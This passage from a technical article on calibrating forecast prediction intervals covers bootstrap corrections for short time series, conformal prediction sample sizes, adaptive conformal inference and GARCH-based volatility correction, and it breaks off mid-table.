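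Better coverage does not necessarily improve the interval score. With a true standard deviation of 1, the average score in the ten-observation example is 3.86 both before and after the 80 percent interval is corrected. The extra width adds almost exactly as much to the score as the reduction in penalties for misses takes away. The best-scoring half-width, 1.37s, lies between the two and covers 77.5 percent of outcomes. A forecaster who has promised 80 percent coverage should still make the correction, but it makes almost no difference to a user who judges intervals only by their score.

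*Comparing predictive distributions in EMOS* reports a similar result for weather forecasts, using a method that turns a collection of weather-model runs into a normal distribution. In simulations, the bootstrap correction always improved the coverage of prediction intervals. It also improved the logarithmic score, which rates whole distributions, but left another such score, the continuous ranked probability score, about the same.

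### Corrections for short time series

For time series there is usually no exact formula to reproduce. Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni tested the method on three kinds of series in *Bootstrap Calibrated Predictive Distributions for Time Series*: an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5; an MA(1), or moving average, in which each value depends on the current and previous shocks; and an ARCH(1), in which the variance is larger after a value far from zero. All the shocks were normal, and the forecaster always fitted the same kind of model that had generated the series.

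The table gives the coverage of upper limits (the share of outcomes below them). It also includes corrections that statisticians had derived through long algebraic approximations. The AR(1) and ARCH(1) figures are for series whose last value was zero.

| Process and target | Observations | No correction | Algebraic correction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), 90% | 25 | 87.1% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
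| AR(1), 90% | 50 | 88.7% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| MA(1), 90% | 25 | 85.9% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| MA(1), 90% | 50 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| ARCH(1), 95% | 25 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| ARCH(1), 95% | 50 | 94.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

An upper and a lower 90 percent limit form an 80 percent interval. By symmetry, outcomes fall outside each limit in the first row equally often, so the AR(1) interval covers 74.2 percent of outcomes without correction and 80.0 percent with it. The shortfall with these 25 observations is similar to the shortfall with ten independent ones.

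For the AR(1) and the ARCH(1), the simulated pasts all end at the last value of the real series, so the correction applies to the current state of the series and not just to the average over all states. This matters most for the ARCH(1). If the last of 25 values is 2, a 99 percent limit covers 97.2 percent of outcomes without correction and 98.1 percent with the simulated correction. The algebraic correction lowers coverage to 96.3 percent.

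The method works less well for persistent series. In *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, the same three researchers used 20 observations of an AR(1) series, with a last value of 1, to set upper limits meant to stay above all of the next five values with 90 percent probability. The correction raised joint coverage from 86.2 to 89.7 percent when the coefficient was 0.5, but from 80.9 to only 86.1 percent when it was 0.8. This is probably because estimated coefficients tend to be too low in short series, which makes the simulated series less persistent than the real one, so the simulation understates how much the real one can vary.

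The correction helps little when the series is long, because the estimation error is small. Wolf and Wunderli got good results without it for series of 100 and 400 observations.

### Luck in the sample at hand

The 80 percent in all these results is an average over many possible samples, so the interval from any one sample may be much too narrow or too wide. With samples of ten normal observations, s is at least 32 percent too low in a tenth of samples, and the corrected interval then covers at most 68 percent of outcomes. In another tenth, s is at least 28 percent too high, and the interval covers at least about 94 percent if the sample mean is close to the true mean.

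Simulation can't remove this variation, because the ten observations don't show whether s is too low or too high. More generally, Beran (1992) proved in *Controlling Conditional Coverage Probability in Prediction* that coverage for the sample at hand usually can't approach the target faster than 1/√n, although average coverage can approach it as fast as any whole power of 1/n with enough refinement. Halving the typical error for one sample therefore takes about four times as many observations.

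### Choosing methods with generated series

The simulations described so far each imitate one dataset. A forecaster with thousands of series to forecast can instead simulate a large, varied collection of series and use it to learn which method gives good intervals for each kind.

Wang and colleagues generated 80,000 series for this purpose, half of them monthly and a quarter each yearly and quarterly. Their generator, GRATIS, uses mixture autoregressive models. Li, Li and Kang (2023) explain in *Forecasting large collections of time series* that such a model contains several autoregressions and generates each new value from one of them, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If one autoregression has small shocks and another has large ones, the series has heavy tails. GRATIS also draws the coefficients and other parameters at random for each series, so the collection includes many kinds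 of behavior.

Wang and colleagues held back the end of each generated series and fitted eight forecasting methods to the rest. They scored each method's intervals on the held-back values with the scaled interval score. For each method, they fitted a regression that predicts this score from 42 features of the series' history, such as its length, the strength of its seasonality and its autocorrelation. For a new series, methods with better predicted scores get more weight, and the combined interval uses these weights to average the methods' lower ends and upper ends.

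They also tried dropping weak methods. The best rule on the generated series was to drop any method whose weight was less than a fifth of the largest. For example, if the largest weight is 0.3, any method with a weight below 0.06 is dropped.

The test used 95,000 real series from the M4 competition. The table gives the scaled interval scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Yearly, 80% | Quarterly, 80% | Monthly, 80% | All, 80% | All, 95% |
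|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 18.64 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 8.56 | 15.03 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 20.45 | 6.22 | 4.90 | 9.00 | 18.45 |
| Equal average of all methods | 19.68 | 6.18 | 5.37 | 9.04 | 16.16 |
| Learned weights, all methods | 16.34 | 5.73 | 4.73 | 7.79 | 14.16 |
| Learned weights, weak methods dropped | 16.58 | 5.75 | 4.67 | 7.83 | 14.26 |

Both learned combinations beat each individual method in the pool. Over all series, the combination that kept all the methods scored 9 percent better than exponential smoothing at the 80 percent level and 6 percent better at the 95 percent level. So the regressions trained on artificial series were useful on real ones.

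The exact weights mattered little. An equal average of the methods that passed the cutoff scored 7.83 at the 80 percent level, the same as the weighted version. The cutoff was chosen because it gave the best scores on the generated series, but on the M4 data it improved the average score only for monthly series.

Combining the methods did not correct their low coverage. On yearly series, the 95 percent intervals that combined all the methods covered 83.5 percent of outcomes, slightly fewer than the 83.9 percent for exponential smoothing alone. A weighted average of intervals can't be wider than the widest of them, so averaging can't fix the coverage when every method's intervals are too narrow. The winner of the M4 competition had a 95 percent score of 11.59, compared with 14.16 for the best learned combination, and its coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. The winner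 also had no access to the test data, which were already public when Wang and colleagues ran their study.

Wang and colleagues state their main assumption, that the generated and real series come from the same population. Earlier work gave this some support by showing that the features of GRATIS series cover the range found in the M4 data. They also drew the lengths of the generated series from those in M4. A company with different data, such as sales series that are mostly zeros, would have to check whether the generator produces similar series.

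### Coverage as a training target

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, go further and train a neural network to produce the interval itself. The forecaster specifies a "world", a probability distribution over processes. The network trains only on series simulated from this world and can then forecast a new series without further fitting.

Ordinary training would minimize the average loss over the whole world. This can leave coverage too high for some processes and too low for others, just as a fixed width did for calm and volatile periods. To prevent it, Montero-Manso and Scharth simulate in two stages:

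1. Draw a number of processes from the world.
2. For each process, simulate R separate histories and the future value that follows each.
3. Let the network set a limit for each history, and calculate the share of the R future values that fall below their limits.
4. Square the difference between this share and the target, and average over the processes.
5. Add this penalty to the usual loss for a percentile forecast, which, like the interval score, charges for the distance of a miss.
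6. Adjust the network to reduce the total, and start again with new processes.

The result jumps between hit and miss when an outcome crosses the limit, which gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. The method therefore replaces this jump with a smooth curve from 0 to 1.

The repeated histories in the second step are essential. Suppose the target for an upper limit is 90 percent and the true coverage for some process is p. Without the smoothing, the expected penalty is

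(p − 0.9)² + p(1 − p)/R.

The second term comes from the noise in a share estimated from R cases. With R = 1, the penalty is smallest when p is 100 percent, so it pushes the network towards limits that no outcome exceeds. With R = 10 it is smallest at 94.4 percent, and with R = 100 at 90.4 percent. Real data contain only one history per process, so a forecaster can use this penalty only with simulated series or with strong assumptions about which real series are alike.

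The main test used series of 12 to 64 observations, simulated from stationary AR(5) processes (autoregressions with five lags) with normal shocks. Classical intervals covered too few outcomes because their formulas leave out the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. A network trained only on the average loss had the right coverage on average, but its coverage varied with the first autoregressive coefficient. Adding the penalty made coverage nearly constant across values of this coefficient, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

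Montero-Manso and Scharth also trained a network for whole paths. When 95 percent intervals were set separately for each step, only about 75.5 percent of paths stayed inside every interval. The network trained on whole paths raised that share to 95 percent.

Unlike the bootstrap correction, which calculates the shortfall only for the estimated parameters, the network is trained on many possible parameter values and so can allow for typical errors in estimating them. But the penalty is averaged over processes, so a rare process can have poor coverage without changing the average much. *The Simulacrum* describes a version that concentrates on the worst processes in each batch, but its training is less stable.

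All the coverage results come from series simulated in the same way as the training data. The tests on real data measure only the accuracy of point forecasts. On the 1,001 series of the M1 competition, for example, a network trained on simulated exponential smoothing models had an average percentage error of 17.3, against 17.6 for the best of five conventional ways to fit such models. This is encouraging for the point forecasts but doesn't measure how often an 80 percent interval would contain the real outcome. Montero-Manso and Scharth leave open how well the method performs when the simulation is misspecified.

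### When the simulated world is wrong

Simulating data from a model can correct prediction intervals for estimation error and replace calculations that nobody can do analytically. It can't correct for errors in the model itself, because the simulated past and future both contain them.

Suppose a series is a random walk, but the forecaster believes it returns to a stable mean and uses the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8. As calculated earlier, an 80 percent interval then covers at most 60 percent of real outcomes six steps ahead. Yet every series simulated from the AR(1) returns to its mean, so the simulated coverage is close to 80 percent and the forecaster sees no reason to widen the interval. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the simulated coverage, but not the error from using the wrong model.

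Simulation can also produce intervals that are too wide. With many independent observations and the exponential errors used earlier, simulating from a fitted normal distribution gives the same 80 percent interval as the normal formula, and that interval covers 89.8 percent of outcomes. A residual bootstrap would avoid this mistake because it takes the shape of the errors from the data, but it would not help with the random walk because it still passes the residuals through the AR(1).

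*Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) points out that when the model is wrong, the percentiles of a predictive distribution can miss their stated coverage even as the sample grows without limit. It proposes using the data to decide whether the distribution needs adjusting.

Fonseca and Vidoni (2012), in *A note about calibrated prediction regions and distributions*, report good performance even in examples where the forecasting model was only an approximation. That is plausible if the approximation is close and the sample is small, because estimation error may then be a larger problem than the error in the model. The simulation can't show whether this is so, but even a modest number of held-out errors can help. With 25 independent errors and true coverage of 80 percent, the standard error of the measured coverage is 8 percentage points, so a fall to 60 percent would usually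 be detectable. Errors six steps ahead overlap, so the forecaster would need a longer record to detect the same fall.

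## How many calibration errors are needed

Split conformal prediction guarantees 80 percent coverage only on average over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. Most forecasters have only one set, and may use the half-width calculated from it for years. If the errors in that set happen to be small, every interval based on it is too narrow.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

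If the errors are independent and have a continuous distribution, we can calculate exactly how much the coverage varies. In the earlier example with 19 absolute errors, the half-width for 80 percent was the 16th smallest error. We can replace each error with the share of all possible errors that are smaller, so an error larger than 70 percent of them becomes 0.7. Whatever the shape of the error distribution, these shares are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 16th smallest share is the interval's coverage, because the interval contains exactly the outcomes whose errors are no larger than the 16th smallest error.

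The coverage therefore has the distribution of the 16th smallest of 19 random numbers, which is a beta distribution with parameters 16 and 4. For the error of rank k among n, the parameters are k and n + 1 − k. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean is 1 − α and the variance is

α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

| Calibration errors | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
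|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80% | 8.7 points | 64% to 92% |
| 99 | 80% | 4.0 points | 73% to 86% |
| 999 | 80% | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this proof, but *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces the result to the theory of tolerance regions, which Wilks, Scheffé and Tukey developed in the 1940s.

The ranking argument behind the 80 percent average requires only that the calibration cases and one new case be exchangeable. The beta distribution requires a stronger assumption, such as independence. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that the beta distribution also holds if the calibration cases and the whole sequence of future cases are exchangeable.

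Marques F. uses the distribution to calculate how many errors a forecaster needs. For a nominal 80 percent interval, at least 40 errors are needed for a 90 percent probability that coverage is within 10 percentage points of 80 percent. Getting within 5 points with the same probability takes 170 errors, and getting within 1 point takes 4,326. Most forecasters with a single monthly series can hope to get within 5 or 10 points, but not within 1.

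*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that measuring coverage on new data adds a second source of noise. With n calibration errors and m independent test cases, the variance of the measured coverage is about 0.16 × (1/n + 1/m) for an 80 percent interval. If n is 99 and m is 100, the standard deviation is 5.6 percentage points. With 1,600 test cases it is still 4.1 points, because more test cases don't reduce the noise from the calibration set. A measured coverage of 74 percent over 1,600 cases would show that this interval is too narrow, but it would be weak evidence against the calibration method, since about 8 percent of calibration sets of this size would give coverage that low.

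Calibrating separately for different kinds of case makes each calibration set smaller. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give the example of models that predict stress on an aircraft. Engineers want an interval for each region, but some regions have few data points even when the whole dataset is large. Vovk suggests that a typical group should have at least about 100 cases. By that standard, if one period in three is volatile, a forecaster who wants separate widths for calm and volatile periods needs about 300 errors in total.

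### Guaranteeing coverage for one calibration set

A forecaster who can't accept a large risk that the interval will cover too few outcomes can use a higher rank. The beta distribution gives the rank needed, for example, for a 90 percent probability that the interval from this one calibration set covers at least 80 percent of future outcomes. The last column of the table shows roughly how much wider the interval becomes if the errors are normally distributed.

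| Calibration errors | Usual rank for 80% | Rank for the stronger guarantee | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16th | 18th | 28% |
| 99 | 80th | 85th | 12% |
| 999 | 800th | 816th | 4% |

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a guarantee of this kind for small calibration sets. The extra width seems worthwhile if one interval will support many decisions and low coverage would be dangerous. A shop that recalibrates regularly needs the guarantee less, because periods of too much and too little coverage partly cancel out over the years. They cancel out slowly if most of the old errors stay in the calibration set.

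### The smallest calibration set that works

The minimums given earlier, 19 errors for a 95 percent interval and 99 for a 99 percent one, come from a simple rule. Even an interval as wide as the largest calibration error misses when the new error is larger still, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). This must be no more than α, so

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

With a separate cut-off for each end, the minimum rises to 39 errors for 95 percent and 199 for 99 percent.

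These minimums are enough for a finite interval with the right average coverage, but coverage from a single calibration set can still be well below the target. With 19 absolute errors, the half-width of the 95 percent interval is the largest error, and a tenth of calibration sets give coverage below 88.6 percent. With 99 errors and a 99 percent interval, a tenth give coverage below 97.7 percent. In both cases, the intervals from these sets miss more than twice as often as stated.

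### The price of not assuming normal errors

A forecaster could use the same held-out errors to estimate the standard deviation in the normal formula instead of sorting them. If the errors are normal, this gives a steadier half-width because every error contributes to the estimate. The improvement can be calculated for independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The normal half-width is z times the root mean square of the errors. In large samples the root mean square has variance σ²/(2n), so the half-width has variance

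z²σ²/(2n).

For the sorted errors, Lee and Scholtes prove a result that also allows for dependence. The variance of a cut-off value is approximately

ν²/(nf²),

where f is the density of the errors at the cut-off and ν² is n times the variance of the share of errors below the true cut-off. A low density makes the cut-off less certain because there are few errors near it. For independent errors ν² is p(1 − p), where p is the nominal coverage. If φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, the density of the absolute errors is 2φ(z)/σ, and the half-width has variance

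p(1 − p)σ²/(4nφ(z)²).

Dividing this by the variance of the normal half-width gives

p(1 − p)/(2z²φ(z)²).

At 80 percent coverage, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the ratio is 1.58. The table also gives the standard error with 100 calibration errors, as a percentage of the half-width.

| Nominal coverage | Variance ratio | Standard error, normal formula | Standard error, sorted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
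| 50% | 2.7 | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 1.58 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 1.56 | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3.6 | 7.1% | 13.4% |

For an 80 percent interval, 100 sorted errors determine the half-width about as precisely as 63 errors in the normal formula. With 100 errors in each method, the standard deviation of coverage is 4.0 percentage points for sorting and 3.2 for the formula. This loss of precision is modest, and sorting doesn't require knowing the shape of the error distribution. The loss is much larger at 99 percent, where 100 sorted errors give only the precision of 28 in the formula, because only about one error in a hundred lies beyond the cut-off.

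### When the sorted errors win

If the errors are not normal, the normal formula gives a half-width that is wrong by some share b even with unlimited data. With few errors the steadier formula can still be closer to the truth. With many errors, its noise disappears but its bias remains. Measured as a share of the half-width, the average squared errors at 80 percent are

normal formula: b² + 1/(2n)

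sorted errors: 1.58/(2n).

They are equal when b² = 0.58/(2n), so the sorted errors win once n exceeds about

0.29/b².

If assuming normality makes the half-width 10 percent too wide or too narrow, the break-even is about 29 errors, and if the half-width is off by 5 percent, the break-even is about 116. For other levels, 0.29 becomes half the amount by which the variance ratio exceeds one. When the half-width is off by 10 percent, the break-even is about 41 errors at the 95 percent level and 128 at the 99 percent level.

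Squared error is a sensible measure because, near the best half-width, the interval score worsens roughly in proportion to the square of the mistake. The rule is still only rough, since it assumes independent errors centered on zero, uses large-sample formulas, and treats the two variances as if the errors were nearly normal. A forecaster also rarely knows b. For the exponential errors used earlier, the normal half-width is 36 percent too wide, and the rule gives a break-even of two or three errors, which is too few to set an 80 percent interval by sorting.

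The rule understates the case for sorting when errors have heavy tails, because the estimated standard deviation is then noisier. With 100 errors from the rescaled t distribution used earlier, the standard error of the 80 percent half-width is 0.18 for the normal formula and 0.12 for the sorted errors, so sorting gives less noise as well as less bias.

Dependence between errors raises the number needed. In a random walk, successive six-step forecast errors share most of their shocks. If the shocks are normal, ν² for the 80 percent half-width is about three times as large as with independent errors, so a forecaster needs about 300 of these errors to estimate the half-width as precisely as 100 independent ones would. The break-even rises less, from 29 to about 43 for a 10 percent mistake, because dependence also makes the normal half-width noisier. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta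 Laws* (2026) measures how far the coverage departs from the beta distribution when the data are not independent.

### A normal interval from held-out errors

The simplest compromise uses the held-out errors and assumes only that they are normally distributed. At each horizon, Lee and Scholtes calculate the mean and standard deviation of the errors, shift the interval by the mean, and multiply the standard deviation by the normal multiplier to set the width.

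Lee and Scholtes compared intervals from the normal formula with intervals from sorted errors in simulations of an AR(1) process with normal shocks and 120 observations. One step ahead, the nominal 80 percent intervals covered 79.2 percent of outcomes with the normal formula and 77.9 percent with sorted errors. They attribute the gap to the fact that sorting needs more errors, especially for cut-offs far out in the tails.

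With a few dozen errors and no strong sign of skewness or heavy tails, assuming normality is a good compromise for an 80 percent interval. It is riskier at 99 percent, where it most reduces the number of errors needed but the forecaster has hardly any errors far enough into the tails to check the assumption.

### Pooling errors across series

A company with 50 similar products and 20 held-out errors for each has 1,000 errors in total. To use them together, the forecaster

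1. divides each error by a measure of its series' usual variation, such as the average error of a naive forecast on earlier data;
2. sorts the scaled errors from all the series and finds the cut-off;
3. multiplies the cut-off by each series' own measure to get its half-width.

If the measure comes from about the same amount of history in every series, the scaled errors also include the noise in estimating the measure. But the 1,000 errors may provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones, because a cold month or a recession affects many products at once.

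Pooling works well if the scaled errors have similar distributions in all the series. If the distributions differ substantially, a single cut-off can give higher coverage in some series than in others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* makes this point about groups of cases in general.

Suppose the scaled errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the series and 1.2 in the other half. The pooled 80 percent interval covers 84 percent of outcomes in the first half and 76 percent in the second. Calibrating each series separately would remove this 4-point error but add the noise of a small calibration set. If the errors are independent, that noise is larger than 4 points until each series has about 95 errors. If the second standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the pooled interval covers 89 and 71 percent, and separate calibration becomes better at about 18 errors per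 series. Pooling is therefore worthwhile for short series even when they differ noticeably.

### Smoothing across horizons

The forecaster can also combine information from neighboring horizons. With 60 independent normal errors at a horizon, an 80 percent half-width estimated from the sorted errors has a standard error of about 11 percent. In a random walk, the correct half-width grows by only 4 percent between 11 and 12 steps ahead, so sampling error can easily make the estimated half-width shrink. Chatfield suggested averaging over neighboring horizons but knew of no published advice on how to do it.

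A plain average works badly at the shortest horizons, where the width changes fastest. For a random walk with a shock standard deviation of 1, the correct half-widths at the first three steps are 1.28, 1.81 and 2.22. Their average, 1.77, is close to the correct value for the second step. But the first step has a neighbor on only one side, and averaging 1.28 with 1.81 would make its interval 21 percent too wide. Leaving the first horizon alone and smoothing the later ones is safer. Averaging three horizons also removes less noise than tripling the number of errors would, because errors at neighboring horizons contain many of the same shocks.

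### Longer fitting windows leave fewer errors

In a single time series, fitting and calibration compete for the same observations. If Lee and Scholtes fit each forecast to a window of w observations, a series of length n gives

n − h − w + 1

errors at horizon h. With 120 observations and a window of 30, there are 90 errors one step ahead and 81 ten steps ahead. A window of 60 leaves 60 and 51. The longer window gives better forecasts, but fewer errors from which to set the width.

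In Lee and Scholtes's simulations with 120 observations, windows of 20 to 30 gave good coverage. The same range worked best for monthly exchange rates. They advise having at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead.

These results are about coverage, and a forecaster who also cares about width might choose a longer window. Suppose the process doesn't change, the errors are independent and normal, and estimating the model multiplies the error variance by 1 + 3/w, as in the earlier example with three parameters. Lengthening the window from 25 to 60 then makes the correct one-step interval about 3 percent narrower. It also leaves 60 errors for calibration instead of 95, but the extra noise in the half-width worsens the average interval score by only about 0.4 percent, so the longer window still has the better score.

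A forecaster can also calibrate with short windows but make the real forecast from all the data. With 120 observations and windows of 30, this leaves 90 calibration errors. Under the same assumptions, these errors are slightly larger than the final model's, so a nominal 80 percent interval covers about 82 percent of outcomes.

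## Dependence, drift and several steps ahead

The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction assumes that the cases could equally well have come in any order, but in a time series the order matters. Suppose a forecaster has collected 100 errors in a calm stretch, where their standard deviation was 1, and the series then turns volatile, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The next error is much more likely than any of the first 100 to be one of the largest. An 80 percent interval with a half-width of 1.28, set from the calm errors, covers only 34 percent of outcomes in the volatile stretch.

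Splitting the series at random into fitting and calibration data would make this worse, because the calibration cases would lie between the fitting cases in time and share their conditions, while the real forecast is for a time after both. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) therefore fits the model to earlier data and calibrates on later data. That order imitates real forecasting, but it does not make the errors exchangeable.

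### A guarantee for stationary series

Lee and Scholtes replace exchangeability with the requirement that the process be stationary, so its statistical behavior does not change over time, and ergodic, so one long series eventually shows all of that behavior. A series that keeps switching between calm and volatile periods with fixed probabilities satisfies both conditions. A permanent rise in volatility violates stationarity. A process that stays forever near a level drawn at random at the start is stationary but not ergodic, because a single series shows only one of the possible levels.

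The proof has three steps:

1. The forecaster applies the same rule to the last w observations every time, so each h-step error is the same function of w + h consecutive observations. The errors are therefore stationary and ergodic too.
2. As the series grows, the share of recorded errors below any given value converges to the probability of an error below it.
3. If the density of the errors is positive and finite around the true cut-off, the cut-off from the sorted errors converges to the true one.

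None of these steps requires the model to be correct. A bad model produces a different distribution of errors, but the cut-offs taken from the sorted errors converge to those of that distribution, so the intervals have the stated coverage on average.

The first step fails if the fitting window expands, because the early errors then come from models fitted to less data and tend to be larger. Lee and Scholtes therefore rule out expanding windows, but in practice the effect is often small. Suppose that estimation multiplies the error variance by 1 + 3/w, as in the earlier example with three parameters, and that the window expands from 10 to 119 observations before the real forecast uses 120. The half-width calculated from the recorded errors is then about 2 percent too large, and the coverage of an 80 percent interval is about 81 percent.

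A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns only marginal coverage. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster always predicts its long-run mean. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.67, so the 80 percent half-width converges to 2.14. Average coverage is exactly 80 percent, but the interval covers 97 percent of outcomes when the last value was at the mean and only 40 percent when it was 3 units above. A correct model would remove this problem, though an interval of constant width would still cover too few outcomes in volatile periods.

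### Overlapping errors

Forecasts several steps ahead add a further kind of dependence. In a random walk, the six-step error of a forecast made in January is the sum of the shocks from February to July. For a forecast made in February, it is the sum of the shocks from March to August. The two errors share five of their six shocks, so their correlation is 5/6. In general, h-step errors from forecasts made k periods apart have a correlation of

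1 − k/h

for k up to h, and zero beyond that. Other processes give different correlations, but the same cut-off holds for the best linear forecasts of any stationary series: Wang and Hyndman note that their h-step errors behave like a moving average of at most h − 1 past shocks.

The cost depends on what the forecaster estimates. For the average error, which measures bias, the variance with n overlapping errors is that of n independent errors multiplied by

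1 + 2[(1 − 1/h) + (1 − 2/h) + … + 1/h] = h.

Sixty six-step errors from a random walk therefore measure the bias about as precisely as ten independent errors. Overlap reduces precision less for the half-width, which depends only on the sizes of the errors, because sizes are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves. With normal shocks, overlap multiplies the variance of the 80 percent half-width by about six at twelve steps, compared with the factor of three given earlier for six steps.

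The earlier example, with 120 months of data and a first fit to 60 of them, gave 49 twelve-month errors. If the series is a random walk, a half-width estimated from these errors is only about as precise as one estimated from eight or nine independent errors. Keeping only every twelfth error would remove the overlap but leave just five errors, so it is better to use all 49 and treat the half-width as a rough estimate. Lee and Scholtes point out that the cut-offs still converge to the right values despite the dependence, but more slowly.

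### Forgetting old errors

If the process changes permanently, the theorem no longer applies, and the obvious remedy is to calibrate on recent errors. Suppose the forecaster calibrates on the last 100 errors, and the standard deviation of new errors suddenly doubles. Coverage of an 80 percent interval immediately falls to 48 percent. It recovers to about 66 percent after 50 periods, when half the calibration set is new, and to 80 percent after 100. With only 30 errors, coverage would recover in 30 periods, but the interval's half-width would always be much noisier.

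The forecaster can also give old errors less weight instead of dropping them. In tests on electricity prices, Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, let the weights fall by 1 percent per period. With a long history, such a calibration set is about as informative as 200 equally weighted errors. If the weights are fixed in advance, a weaker finite-sample guarantee still holds. Coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how much the distribution has changed, and changes that affect recent errors count most. This result explains why weighting helps, but it does not guarantee any particular coverage, because a forecaster rarely knows how much the distribution has changed.

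### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, reacts to the misses themselves. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, which may differ from the target, and takes the half-width from the calibration errors as if the working rate were the target. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bellman Conformal Inference*, give the rule for changing it after each outcome:

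new working rate = old working rate + step × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.016 and a hit raises it by 0.004. One miss and four hits cancel out, which is the right balance for an 80 percent interval. Three misses in a row take the working rate from 0.2 to 0.152, and with normal errors the interval becomes 12 percent wider.

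When the working rate is at or below zero, the interval is infinitely wide, so the next outcome must be a hit and the rate rises. When the rate is at or above one, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the rate falls. These extremes make the guarantee possible because they keep the working rate within one step of the range from 0 to 1.

We can now add up all the changes. If M of the first T outcomes are misses, the working rate has changed by

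step × (target × T − M).

Dividing by step × T shows that the gap between the actual miss rate, M/T, and the target equals the total change in the working rate divided by step × T. The total change is limited, so the gap must shrink as T grows. For a starting rate a, Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, gives the bound as

(the larger of a and 1 − a, plus the step) / (step × T).

With a starting rate of 0.2 and a step of 0.02, the bound is 41/T. Over 1,000 forecasts, coverage must lie between 75.9 and 84.1 percent, however the series behaves and however bad the model is. Even an opponent who chose each outcome after seeing the interval could not push coverage outside this range. Over 100 forecasts the bound is 41 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, and a monthly series takes 83 years to produce 1,000 forecasts.

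A larger step tightens the bound but makes the widths erratic. With a step of 0.1, the bound is 9/T, or 0.9 percentage points over 1,000 forecasts, but three misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.2 to −0.04, which makes the next interval infinite. Wang and Hyndman tested 90 percent intervals on four datasets, using steps between 0.035 and 0.065. Depending on the dataset and horizon, between 12 and 89 percent of the intervals had at least one infinite end, which they replaced with a finite one based on the largest error so far.

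Manokhin found that MAPIE, a widely used Python package, prevents infinite intervals by holding the working rate between 0 and 1, and tested the effect at a target miss rate of 10 percent. On three drifting series the miss rates were 13.7, 19.8 and 33.4 percent, all above the bound of 10.6 percent. Without the limits the rate was 10.1 percent. With the limits, a miss near the boundary lowers the working rate by less than a full step, so the sum above no longer balances. On independent data the two versions missed 10.1 and 10.0 percent of outcomes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault.

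### What a long-run average can hide

The bound limits only the total number of misses, so the misses can still cluster in volatile periods, as they did with the fixed width in the first section. An infinite interval also counts as a hit, so a stretch of these useless intervals can offset a stretch with too many misses.

Unadjusted intervals for bike rentals in Washington show the same pattern. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, examined 80 percent intervals from three pretrained forecasting models. Overall coverage was close to 80 percent, but it fell below 60 percent over some stretches of 100 forecasts. The forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks and a shortage of bikes presumably matters most.

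Adaptive conformal inference would correct such a stretch slowly, because each miss moves the working rate by the same amount, however far the outcome falls outside the interval. In the earlier example of the series that turns volatile, if the calibration set still holds only calm errors, about two thirds of outcomes miss at first, so the working rate falls by about 0.009 per period on average. After ten periods it is about 0.115, and the half-width has grown from 1.28 to 1.58, when it should be 3.72. Adding the new errors to the calibration set speeds this up, but the forecaster still has to wait for those errors to occur.

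### Predicting the next error's size

Cho and Matteson use the size of each error to predict the volatility of the next one. Their method starts from a forecaster that already gives some measure of spread:

1. Divide each past error by the spread the forecaster gave for it.
2. Fit a GARCH model, a standard model of changing volatility, to these scaled errors.
3. Use it to predict a correction factor for the next forecast's spread.
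4. Multiply the spread by this factor, and take the two ends of the interval from a distribution fitted to the scaled errors, which may be skewed or heavy-tailed.

In the simplest GARCH model, the square of the correction factor is

s² = ω + a × (last scaled error)² + b × (last s²).

With ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the long-run average of s² is 1. If s² was 1 and the last scaled error was 3, the new s² is 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.6. Its square root is 1.61, so the next interval is 61 percent wider. In adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.02, the same miss would lower the working rate from 0.2 to 0.184 and widen a normal interval by 4 percent. Cho and Matteson prove a related result for a rule that moves the half-width itself by a fixed step. If volatility jumps by a large enough amount and the jump shows up in the first new error, the GARCH half-width is closer to the right one at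 the next forecast than that rule's half-width.

They tested the method on four series and measured coverage over every stretch of 100 consecutive forecasts. The table shows how far that coverage typically was from 80 percent when Chronos, one of the three pretrained models, forecast one to four steps ahead. The last two columns give the corrected intervals' overall coverage and their median width relative to that of Chronos's own intervals.

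| Series | Chronos's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Volatility-corrected | Corrected: coverage | Corrected: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.9 points | 10.0 points | 5.1 points | 82.3% | 6% wider |
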